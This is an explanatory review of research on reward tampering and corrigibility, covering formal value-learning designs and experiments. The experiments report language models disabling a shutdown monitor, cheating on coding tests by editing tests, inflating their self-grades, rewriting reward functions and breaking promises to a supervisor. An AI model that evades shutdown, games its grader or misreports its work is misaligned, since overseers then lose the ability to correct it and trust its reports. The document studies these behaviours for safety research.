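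In Hibbard's proof, the agent never changes its policy, but he argues that it can still improve its predictions by learning a better model from its history. He says it has to learn this way because it cannot use its existing model to look ahead and judge whether another model would be more accurate. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* treats this learning as part of the agent's definition, not as an action the agent chooses. This explains how the agent can keep learning, but it doesn't cover a robot that can interfere with its own retraining.

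### Rewarding the agent for accepting updates

An agent that ignores future changes maximises a hypothetical quantity, the reward it would get if its goal never changed. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, makes this quantity something the agent can learn from experience. The agent can refuse any update to its goal at no cost, but receives a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting. Let $Q(s, a_0)$ be the long-term value, under the original goal, of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and refusing updates. The new reward for the action is

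$$R_C(s, a) = Q(s, a_0) + \begin{cases} \delta & \text{if the agent accepts updates,} \\ 0 & \text{if it refuses them.} \end{cases}$$

The agent maximises only this immediate reward, with a discount factor of 0. It can still plan well, because $Q$ already includes the long-term results.

Suppose an agent earns 10 points by reaching a target, but on the direct route there is a probability of ½ that someone will ask it to shut down. The agent can block these requests by first pressing a button, which subtracts 1 point.

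| Action | Original goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept | 5 | $10 + \delta$ |
| Press the button, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button, accept | 9 | $9 + \delta$ |

Under the new goal, the agent takes the direct route and accepts shutdown. If the designer had merely forbidden the agent to refuse shutdown, it would have pressed the button.

Hudson proves that the new goal gives no incentive to avoid updates sent through approved channels, and that the agent performs as well as before until someone requests an update. For this to hold, the original goal must place no value on its own preservation, and an action's results must not depend on which goal the agent holds. Blocking updates must also reduce the agent's utility at least slightly, or the agent has no reason to prefer allowing them.

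The timing of the reward also removes the incentive to tamper with the goal. The agent receives the reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so the action cannot change the reward. This still works if training leads the agent to value the reward number itself. Hudson also proves that when the agent has enough ways to influence its future goal, only goals that ignore an action's actual consequences in this way are safe against all such errors in training.

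In one of Hudson's experiments, three language models were given coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, while a monitor could shut them down. When their instructions gave them the ordinary goal and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it in 73 per cent of cases. With the transformed goal, they did so in 1 per cent. The models still cheated about 92 per cent of the time, because the transformation leaves the original task unchanged. Someone still has to notice the mistake and request an update, and the agent may do considerable damage before then.

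## Can an agent learn its utility from reward without steering the evidence?

Hudson's agent lets people correct its goal but does not look for mistakes in the goal. A value learner does, because it treats its percepts, including any reward, as evidence about which utility function is right. However, its actions affect what evidence it receives.

### Dewey's value learner

Dewey proposed this design in the same paper as the observation-utility maximiser. Instead of one function $U$, the agent has a pool of candidates and weights each by its probability given the complete history $h = a_1 e_1 \ldots a_m e_m$:

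$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \ldots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \xi(e_1 \ldots e_m \mid a_1 \ldots a_m) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h).$$

The weights depend on what the agent will have seen by the end, rather than on what it has seen so far. *Value learners & wireheading* explains why with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich but doesn't know whether the customer is at home or at work. Suppose that both are equally likely, a correct delivery is worth 1, and finding out where the customer is lowers the score by 0.1. Delivering to either place is worth 0.5 under the drone's present weights, so finding out first would reduce the score to 0.4. Finding out is worth 0.9 under the weights the drone will have afterwards.

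The designer fixes the rule $P(U \mid h)$ in advance, so the inner sum is itself a fixed function of the history:

$$\bar U(h) = \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h).$$

The value learner is therefore an observation-utility maximiser with the function $\bar U$, and the designer can make the same mistakes as with any other utility over histories. If the rule treats every number from the judge's keyboard as an honest verdict, the agent could lose on purpose, seize the keyboard and type 1. The history would then support a utility function that values lost games, and the agent would score well by that function.

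*Value learners & wireheading* suggests testing for such flaws by imagining that the agent has a magic button that rewrites the brains of the people who supply its evidence. If pressing the button has positive expected utility for the agent, the design is unsafe.

### Evidence the agent would rather avoid

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that is unsure whether it should bake cakes or kill people, and assigns probability ½ to each. It can make one cake or cause three deaths. Each cake counts as one unit of utility if baking is the right goal, and each death counts as one unit if killing is. The agent can first ask its programmer which goal is right, and will believe the answer.

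| Expected answer | Values used to judge the outcome | Ask | Don't ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either, equally likely | Present values | 1 | 1.5 |
| Either, equally likely | Values after the answer | 2 | 1.5 |
| Certainly "cake" | Values after the answer | 1 | 1.5 |

The first row repeats the drone's mistake of judging later actions by present values. Armstrong thinks Dewey's paper partly makes the same mistake, because it does not separate worlds the agent cannot tell apart. In the last row, the agent calculates correctly but still causes three deaths by refusing to ask. It can predict the answer, but its values stay evenly split until it hears the answer, so it avoids asking. If cakes were the easier option, it would even give up some utility to ask.

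As a remedy, Armstrong proposes a condition named conservation of expected ethics. For every utility function $u$ and every action $a$,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[P(u \text{ is right} \mid \text{what the agent learns after } a)\bigr] = P(u \text{ is right}).$$

The agent is allowed to learn, but no action may shift its beliefs in a direction it can predict. The last row violates this, because asking would predictably raise the probability of "cake" from ½ to 1.

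The condition is still too weak when facts and values mix. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. It expects 1.5 units, because it will make three of the easy thing, which has an even chance of being the right goal. If a reliable source told it that the right goal is the hard one, it would expect only 1 unit, so it avoids hearing this. Its average belief that "cake" is the right goal would be ½ either way, so the condition does not rule out this avoidance. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold conditional on every fact, such as "cake is easy".

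Manipulation can also leave the average unchanged. *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* describes an AI that builds a robot to rewire people at random, so that they answer one way or the other. The AI cannot predict the answer, but the answer no longer reflects what people wanted.

### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter turned these ideas into a concrete design in 2016, which they call value reinforcement learning. The agent takes one action, reaches a state $s$ and receives one reward $r$. It has two sets of beliefs:

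- $B$ concerns what will happen. $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability of receiving the number $r$ there, after any tampering.
- $C$ concerns what is good. $C(u)$ is the prior probability that $u$ is the judge's utility function, and $C(r \mid s)$ is the total probability of the functions that give state $s$ the value $r$.

When the agent receives $r$ in state $s$, it discards every function with $u(s) \ne r$ and rescales the weights of the others to get $C(u \mid s, r)$. The value of an action is its expected utility after this update:

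$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r B(r \mid s) \sum_u u(s)\, C(u \mid s, r).$$

This agent seems to care only about the state, but Everitt and Hutter prove that it is equivalent to a reward maximiser. Every function that survives the update gives the state exactly the value $r$, so the average over those functions is also $r$:

$$\sum_u C(u \mid s, r)\, u(s) = r \quad\Longrightarrow\quad V(a) = \sum_{s,\,r} B(s \mid a)\, B(r \mid s)\, r.$$

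Treating reward as evidence therefore changes nothing. The agent believes whatever reward it receives, so a false reward of 1 convinces it that the state is worth 1. This assumes that at least one candidate utility function predicts the reward received, since otherwise the update is undefined.

In their example, a chess agent can bring about a neutral position or lose the game, and can also set its sensors as it likes. A loss is worth −1 under the true utility function $u_1$ and 1 under $u_2$, while the neutral position is worth 0 under both. The agent has sensible priors, $C(u_1) = 2/3$ and $C(u_2) = 1/3$.

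If the agent loses and makes its sensors report 1, only $u_2$ fits the evidence. The agent becomes certain that losing is good, and the action is worth 1. The neutral position is worth 0, so the agent loses on purpose. It can't just make its sensors report 1 in the neutral position, because neither function predicts a 1 there.

### The consistency constraint

The two sets of beliefs disagree about this trick. $B$ predicts a reward of 1 with certainty, while $C$ gives only a one in three chance that a loss deserves a 1. Everitt and Hutter use the disagreement to detect tampering. They allow an action only if, for every state it might lead to and every reward $r$,

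$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s).$$

| Action | $B$: probability of receiving 1 | $C$: probability that 1 is deserved | Value without constraint | Value with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral position, honest sensors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lose, honest sensors | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Lose, sensors report 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | Not allowed |

The constrained agent chooses the neutral position, as $u_1$ recommends. The general theorem states that for every allowed action,

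$$V(a) = \sum_{s,\,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s).$$

The reward has disappeared from the formula, and the agent values each state by its prior beliefs about what is good. The proof is short. By Bayes' rule, the update multiplies $C(u)$ by $C(r \mid s, u)/C(r \mid s)$, where $C(r \mid s, u)$ is 1 if $u(s) = r$ and 0 otherwise. For an allowed action, the denominator equals $B(r \mid s)$, the probability of receiving $r$. The average weight of $u$ after the update is therefore

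$$\sum_r B(r \mid s)\, C(u)\, \frac{C(r \mid s, u)}{B(r \mid s)} = C(u) \sum_r C(r \mid s, u) = C(u).$$

This is a version of Armstrong's conservation condition. The agent can still learn from the reward it actually receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change anyone's belief about whether there is milk, but seeing milk should. Tampering is like holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes while looking in the fridge.

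The agent only has to compare two of its own probabilities, so the designer does not have to list the actions that count as tampering or find the sensors in the agent's internal representation.

Everitt and Hutter tested the design in a toy model with 20 states, one for each combination of five inner states and four sensor settings. The sensors could be accurate, reverse the sign of the reward, always report −3 or always report 3. The model had seven reward levels, from −3 to 3, and ten candidate utility functions. The reward maximiser and the constrained agent could both go straight to any state. The reward maximiser always chose a state in which the sensors reported 3. The constrained agent chose among the allowed states, and under most settings of the model all of these had accurate sensors.

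The constrained agent first had to work out its prior $C(u)$ from $B$ by solving linear equations for two states that the programmers knew to be honest. Each state gives one equation per reward level, so with seven levels and ten unknown weights, one state is not enough. With two well-chosen states, the agent recovered the prior almost exactly.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes that $B$ and $C$ agree whenever the sensors are accurate, and that at least one action satisfies the constraint. The designer therefore needs a suitable prior over utility functions and, in practice, a few situations in which the sensors are certain to be accurate. Everitt and Hutter do not know how close an approximate match between $B$ and $C$ must be for the result to hold. The candidate utility functions must also not depend on the sensor readings, because a function that takes the received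 reward as the utility fits every reward, true or false.

The approach also assumes that tampering happens only when the agent deliberately chooses it. The constraint removes the motive to tamper but does not rule out every false signal. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ were equally probable in the chess example, a device that swapped 1 and −1 would pass the test after a loss, because $B$ and $C$ would both give each number probability ½. The agent would then learn the opposite of the truth. With the priors of 2/3 and 1/3, the device fails the test after a loss. Everitt and Hutter say it is allowed in that case, but their definition allows it only in the neutral position, where it has no effect.

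An agent that acts only once has no reason to install the swapping device, because it never uses what it learns, but an agent that acts over many steps might have one. Everitt and Hutter left the sequential case open in 2016, and nobody appears to have published a multi-step version of the theorem since. They point out that one obvious extension, maximising expected utility under the agent's current beliefs $C_t(u)$ at each step, fails because the agent would want its future selves to keep those beliefs and so would try to avoid learning. Later work on the sequential case uses other conditions.

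### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a goal and pursue it at the same time. Its "reward function" $R$ scores a complete history $h_n$ of $n$ steps, so it is a utility function in the sense used here. After each complete history, a learning process $\rho$ gives each such function a probability $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$. The agent maximises the expected score under whichever function it ends up with.

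The process is **unriggable** if the agent cannot shift the average of what it will learn. Formally, for every history $h$ so far, the sum

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h, \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R$$

must be the same for every policy $\pi$, where $\xi$ is the agent's mixture over environments. The process is **uninfluenceable** if the right function depends only on which environment $\mu$ the agent is in, so that learning about the goal is ordinary learning about the world. There must be fixed probabilities $P(R \mid \mu)$ such that

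$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi).$$

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The paper's example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. A banker's career scores 10 and a doctor's scores 1.

| What the child believes beforehand | Learning process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, but either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
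| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

In the second case, the child cannot predict either parent's answer, but if the parents disagree, the child's goal still depends on which parent the child asks rather than on any fact about the world. In the third case, the child chooses a goal by choosing whom to ask.

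Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess agent plays White or Black, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal so that it will want the other side to win. The goal is equally likely to be a White win or a Black win whether or not the agent does this, so the process is unriggable. But if the agent wins half its games and can always lose on purpose, reversing the goal raises its expected score from 0.5 to 1. The same kind of swap could pass the 2016 consistency test, but here the agent can gain from it.

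Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. Every unriggable process has the same average reward function, after every complete history, as some uninfluenceable process over a large enough set of environments. The two processes lead to the same optimal behaviour, so the agent that reverses its goal is also optimal for a formally uninfluenceable process. But the equivalent process may need strange goals. In the second case of the table, if both parents would say "banker", the right reward function becomes $\tfrac32 R_{\text{banker}} - \tfrac12 R_{\text{doctor}}$. Being uninfluenceable therefore protects the designer only if each environment is assigned the intended goal.

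Riggable learning is worse, because the agent may choose an action that loses reward under every goal it might adopt. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever goal is right. In the third case of the table, the child still asks her and scores 9 as a banker, because asking the father would lead to a score of only 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions leads the optimal agent to accept a sure loss like this, so an agent with an unriggable process never does.

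### Asking what people would have said

A designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable by changing the question. An agent told to maximise whatever goal someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write the goal itself. If it is told to maximise the goal that someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, then forging the note achieves nothing. Formally, the designer picks a default policy $\pi_0$ and sets

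$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

Armstrong and colleagues compared this counterfactual agent with a standard one on a grid of twelve squares. Money lay one step north of the start and a stethoscope one step south. The father stood one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so her answer defined the right goal. The table gives each agent's average score measured against that goal.

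| Beliefs about the parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Standard | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, answer unknown | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 |

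In the first row, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows, because its goal changes only when it hears it. In the second row, it avoids asking so that its goal stays an even mixture of banker and doctor, under which taking the money scores 4.9.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes another uninfluenceable design, direct learning. The agent tries to maximise the intended reward function, which it never observes and has to infer from data from people. Under assumptions like those for agents that keep their current reward rule, the only reason an agent of either design can have to influence its data is to make the data more informative. This can still be harmful, for example if the agent forcibly interrogates its user.

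Direct learning also depends on a rule for how people's data relate to what they want. The designer has to supply this rule, because the agent never sees the intended reward and so cannot learn the rule from experience. If the rule assumes that people act roughly rationally, the agent will misread data it has corrupted. The counterfactual design avoids this problem but requires the agent to predict accurately what people would have said under the default policy.

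Both designs make later correction harder. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, the designer has to fix much of the process in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

### When reward is the only evidence

An agent that has no wish to steer the evidence may still be unable to learn from it. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study a Markov decision process in which each state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1. The agent sees only the observed reward, but they measure its regret in true reward.

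If the true and observed rewards can differ in any way, no agent does well in every environment. Every environment has a mirror image with the same observed rewards but true rewards of $1 - r$ instead of $r$. An agent acts identically in both, so if its true reward averages 0.9 in one, it averages 0.1 in the other. The worst-case regret of any policy is therefore at least half that of the worst possible policy.

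Everitt and colleagues then make the problem much easier. At most two states are corrupt, the agent can go to any state and stay there, and at least half of the states that might be corrupt have a true reward of ½ or more. They compare a reward maximiser with an agent that uses the observed reward only as evidence of the true one. If $n$ states might be corrupt, both can suffer an average regret per step of

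$$1 - \frac{1}{n},$$

which is 0.99 for a hundred states. For the second agent this holds under almost any prior. After it has visited every state, it settles in the one whose observed reward best suggests a high true reward. But another environment, with exactly the same observed rewards, makes that state corrupt and nearly worthless. As with Cohen's box and camera, the observations cannot tell the agent which case it is in.

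A quantilizer reduces the problem a little by picking at random among the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, so it will probably miss the corrupt ones if they are rare. With $q$ corrupt states out of $N$, the right threshold limits its average regret to $1 - (1 - \sqrt{q/N})^2$, or about 0.06 if one state in a thousand is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid with one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. With four uncorrupted tiles worth 0.9, a standard learning algorithm averaged a true reward of 0.009 and the quantilizer averaged 0.77. With only one such tile, the same quantilizer averaged 0.05.

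### Feedback from other states

The agent fails because it learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it never gets evidence against a falsely high reward observed in a corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore let the agent learn about the reward of one state while it is in another, which they call decoupled feedback. Suppose there are two states with rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one of the states corrupts what the agent observes while there. Each pair below lists the reward of state 1, then state 2.

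| Feedback | Seen from state 1 | Seen from state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own state only | (0, ?) | (?, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Both states | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

In the second row, any other answer would require both states to be corrupt. In general, the agent can learn all the true rewards in a finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states, where $q$ is the largest possible number of corrupt states. With $q = 3$, seven viewpoints are enough, because at least four must be correct and a majority vote therefore gives the true reward. Under either condition, the average regret of the agent that uses reward as evidence tends to zero.

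Ordinary reward meets this condition only when there is no corruption. Stories can meet it, because people can describe almost any situation from almost anywhere. Careful human evaluations can also meet it when the agent receives them back in the laboratory. Watching a person act is a borderline case, because the agent mostly learns about states within easy reach. Everitt and colleagues construct an example in which the agent misperceives a person's actions in one state and stays there forever.

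The theorem assumes a finite number of states, an agent that always knows which state it is in, and corruption that stays the same in each state. An agent that builds a delusion box violates the last assumption. The theorem also does not apply to AIXI's setting, because no complete history occurs twice.

An agent that receives rich feedback may also have an incentive to corrupt it. In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter consider an agent whose reward comes from a separate predictor, which people keep training with new data. In their example, an AI runs a city and learns what residents want through a website. It discovers that it can submit preferences itself, and soon approves all its own actions, including the act of approving them. A predictor trained on good data might assign this low reward at first. But after enough false data it may assign high reward, and the later reward could outweigh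 the initial loss. Slowing the predictor's learning would reduce what the agent gains from submitting false data, but it would also make the predictor slower to learn from people's corrections.

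## Do trained systems try to control their reward?

AIXI pursues reward because it is defined to maximise a sum of rewards. A trained neural network has no such definition. Its developers run an algorithm that adjusts its weights, and any goals the network has are by-products of those adjustments. The arguments about AIXI therefore don't automatically apply to trained systems, and researchers disagree about how far they do.

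### What reward does during training

REINFORCE is one of the simplest algorithms for training a network with reward. After the network takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and receives reward $r$, the algorithm changes the weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the network gave to the action, $b$ is a running average of past rewards, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The gradient points in the direction that makes the action more probable. If past rewards average 0.5, a reward of 1 makes the action more likely next time and a reward of 0 makes it less likely.

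In training, the reward scales the changes to a network's weights, but it doesn't have to be one of the network's inputs. In AIXI, the reward is part of every percept. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) uses this difference to argue that reward shapes a network without becoming its main goal.

Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press updates the robot's network, which is probably processing information about rubbish and bins at the time, so the update strengthens those computations. If the robot later learns that the button causes the updates, training has still given it no motive to seize the button, because thoughts about the button have never led to reward. The robot even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would strengthen the habit of pressing it and make the robot collect less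 rubbish. Everitt's realistic agent keeps its utility function for much the same reason.

Turner argues that favouring networks that earn a lot of reward need not produce networks that seek it, because training selects just as strongly for seeking anything that reliably accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight, training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects.

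Turner accepts that AIXI would take control of its reward, but doubts that any real training process approaches AIXI in the limit. He also allows that trained agents may care about reward to some extent, as some people do. He criticises the idea of a "reward optimiser", an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

### Objections to Turner's argument

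In 2023, Turner added a note saying the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, which adjust behaviour directly without planning with a model of the environment. A system that searches its world model for the plan with the highest predicted reward does pursue reward, much as AIXI does. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024) cites the writer gwern for the view that reward is the target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

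Some algorithms provably find the policy with the highest reward, even if that policy involves tampering. Turner replies that the proofs assume far more exploration than a real agent could survive. This is a fair point about the proofs, but an agent with a good world model can predict the effects of tampering without trying it.

Language models are a harder case for the argument because they learn about rewards, graders and reinforcement learning from text before anyone trains them with reward. Turner's robot starts without thoughts about the button, but a language model may already produce thoughts about its grader, and training will strengthen them if they tend to come before high rewards. Turner mentions pretrained language models but does not analyse them. Turner also concedes that varied training could favour reasoning about reward. If a model has to solve mazes and write sonnets, skill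 at mazes helps with only one of the tasks, while working out what earns reward helps with both.

In an interview on Hear This Idea, Michael Cohen made a simpler argument. He doubted that a system could become far better than any person at obtaining reward "without trying". One example in the interview was a game character trained on levels where the star it has to reach is always on the right. The character may learn to go right instead of to the star. Cohen said that a capable agent placed in a level with the star on the left should try whichever goal seems more plausible and correct itself when it sees the reward. An agent that couldn't do this would be less capable.

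A network that no longer receives reward while it works cannot correct itself in this way, though Cohen expects such networks to be of limited use in some settings.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose developers train a network to play chess with a robot arm, using a judge's numbers as reward. An experiment might support any of three claims about it:

- **It exploits a poor reward rule.** If the judge types 1 for every captured piece, the network may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. The judge's numbers arrive unchanged, but they reward the wrong thing.
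- **It tampers with the signal.** The network changes the information that reaches the judge, or the rule that turns information into reward.
- **It has reward as a goal.** The network acts as it does because it expects reward, and would give up a won game to get the number.

Whether a network tampers with its reward does not show whether reward is its goal. Training may have reinforced tampering simply because it happened to be rewarded, and a network that has reward as a goal may never tamper if it detects no safe opportunity.

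There is plenty of evidence that models find unintended ways to score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reviews several cases. In one, the evaluation organisation METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. Such results give little indication of why models do this.

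### Experiments on tampering

Researchers have been able to produce reward tampering for several years. In 2020, DeepMind's *REALab* passed feedback through movable objects in a simulated world, and agents trained with standard methods learned to interfere with those objects. In 2024, Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* trained language models on a series of increasingly serious exploits. The models then rewrote their own reward function in well under 1 per cent of trials.

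Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested whether control over the reward causes tampering. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and used REINFORCE under one of three conditions:

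- In the control condition, an external score set the reward and the model did not grade itself.
- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the external score still set the reward.
- In the "self-grade" condition, the model's own grade was the reward.

The last two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them must come from the model's control over its reward. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average grade for summaries exceeded the external score by about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and by about 0.55 when it did not. Control over the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the 0.92 gap. For Llama, the self-graded reward rose to about 0.95 while the external score stayed at about 0.05, compared with 0.20 in the control condition.

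The external score for summaries was ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference text. A good summary that uses different words can score badly, so some of the 0.55 may come from ROUGE's harshness rather than overconfidence. This does not affect the comparison between the two conditions. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, the inflation in the honest condition was near zero or negative.

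Africa and Ting also prove that an optimal agent tampers if tampering always gives the highest reward and honest work gives less. Nayebi proved a similar result for the REWIRE action.

The trained models did not have to work this out, because when the grade is the reward, REINFORCE makes high grades more probable after every above-average grade, whatever the summary is like. A network with no concept of reward would learn the same behaviour. The experiment is good evidence that training produces tampering when tampering is easy and greatly increases reward, but it is not evidence that the models had reward as a goal. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic and still got about 75 per cent of the answers right, so a model can tamper without abandoning the task.

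### A shortcut the search never saw

Metoyer's earlier agents, which could reset their artificial needs, had a reward designed by hand. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, asked whether a reward found by automated search would resist the same shortcut. The agents moved around small grid worlds with keys and doors. They had four needs $h_k$, each between 0 and 1, and could relieve them by seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping an object, or opening or closing a door. The extra reward at each step was the fall in the total drive,

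$$V(h) = \sum_k w_k h_k^2.$$

The search took 1,560 training runs to find good values for the weights $w_k$ and for how quickly each need grew and shrank. The chosen reward helped agents learn the two tasks used in the search and a third task that the search had not used. On the third task, agents with the chosen reward succeeded in 46 per cent of episodes on average over training, compared with less than 1 per cent for agents that received only the task reward.

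Metoyer then retrained agents on one of the original tasks with an additional action that set every need to zero. Each need starts at 0.5, so using the action at the first step pays the whole drive at once:

$$0.25 \times (0.554 + 0.632 + 0.966 + 0.406) \approx 0.64.$$

This is also the most extra reward the agent can get in an episode. Without the reset, about two fifths of it comes from picking up the key and opening the door, which probably guides the agent towards the solution. The reset lets the agent collect the full amount without doing either.

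| Result over 20 training runs per condition | Without reset | With reset |
|---|---|---|
| Average success over training | 0.829 | 0.136 |
| Runs that solved the task | 20 | 4 |
| Extra reward per episode | 0.592 | 0.637 |
| Share of late steps spent on the reset action | 0.004% | 7.9% |

The agents with the reset also did worse than agents that had only the task reward, which averaged 0.286, though Metoyer had not planned a statistical test of this difference. None of the training runs in the search included the reset action, so the search could not reject a reward that was vulnerable to it.

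Metoyer decided in advance to call the behaviour "wireheading-like" if success fell well below that of the task-only agents and the typical agent used the reset more than once per episode late in training. The agents met both conditions, but Metoyer warns that the second is weak. An agent choosing at random among its seven actions would reset on 14.3 per cent of steps, almost twice as often as these agents did. The agents with the reset also chose their actions much more randomly than those without it. The experiment shows clearly that the shortcut ruined learning, but not that the agents were pursuing the reset.

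### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To test the third claim, researchers need to know whether a model would act differently if it expected a different reward. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this by changing models' beliefs. They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that described what its grader rewards. The documents never showed a model acting on this information.

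In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference. Models tended to assume that other parties agreed, so following the grader could have been an attempt to please the user. The team therefore changed the documents to describe a conflict. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards completing tasks no matter what while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy learned the reverse.

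Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although they needed it to finish a coding task. The models were checkpoints, versions saved partway through training, from the run that improved the abilities of OpenAI's o3. They had received no safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
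|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the model's belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and by nearly 70 in the late one. Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint already broke the promise about as often as in the first column, so the documents about task completion did not teach it to lie. The documents about honesty largely stopped it from lying. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

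The team also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 sets of tasks. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader over the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the models' preferences changed much less. This makes it unlikely that later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents.

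Training that rewarded cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks that they learned to pass by editing the tests. Since the tests determine the reward, this is reward-function tampering as well as cheating. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents did not mention editing tests, so the models had learned something more general.

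The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short tasks. The team had to adjust the documents many times before the method worked reliably. When tested on models trained to please a known party, the method identified the right party in most cases, but a model trained to please users slightly favored the grader in three of four tests.

### Is reward the goal?

These results are the best evidence so far that expected reward can guide a trained model's choices. In the second column of the table, the late checkpoint usually gave up the task to do what it believed the grader rewarded, which comes close to Turner's definition of a reward optimiser. However, it did what it thought the grader approved of, and the experiment gave it no chance to get the reward by bypassing the grader. Reading so much about honesty may also have made it more honest in general.

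Evidence from inside a network supports the same conclusion. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represents training environments differently depending on how easy they are to exploit. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. METR's August 2026 investigation of agents in an OpenAI evaluation found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how they were scored.

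OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examined o3's written reasoning during the same training run. The model reasoned increasingly about rewards, graders and oversight, including on tasks where the length of its reasoning hardly changed, but the rate at which it successfully exploited its training tasks remained very low.

It is harder to tell whether a model values reward for its own sake or satisfies its grader to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding retraining. The difference matters because a model that values reward itself has the same reason as AIXI to seize control of the reward signal, while a model with another goal has no reason to satisfy graders once they can no longer affect that goal. Højmark and colleagues count both kinds of model as reward-seeking, and their method does not distinguish them.

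*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* led to a dispute over whether trained systems try to control their reward. In its test, the user asks for either an odd or an even number, while a field in the prompt hints that the other kind earns reward. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one. It sometimes did so even when the prompt said that this would be misaligned or that a person would review its reasoning.

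A commenter argued that a model protecting a hidden goal would not misbehave so openly, and that this one was probably seeking immediate reward. One of the post's authors replied that a model might correctly expect such a minor offence to have no serious consequences, and concluded that "we can't tell what it is". The commenter's explanation is simpler, but the argument for it depends on what the model expects its developers to do.

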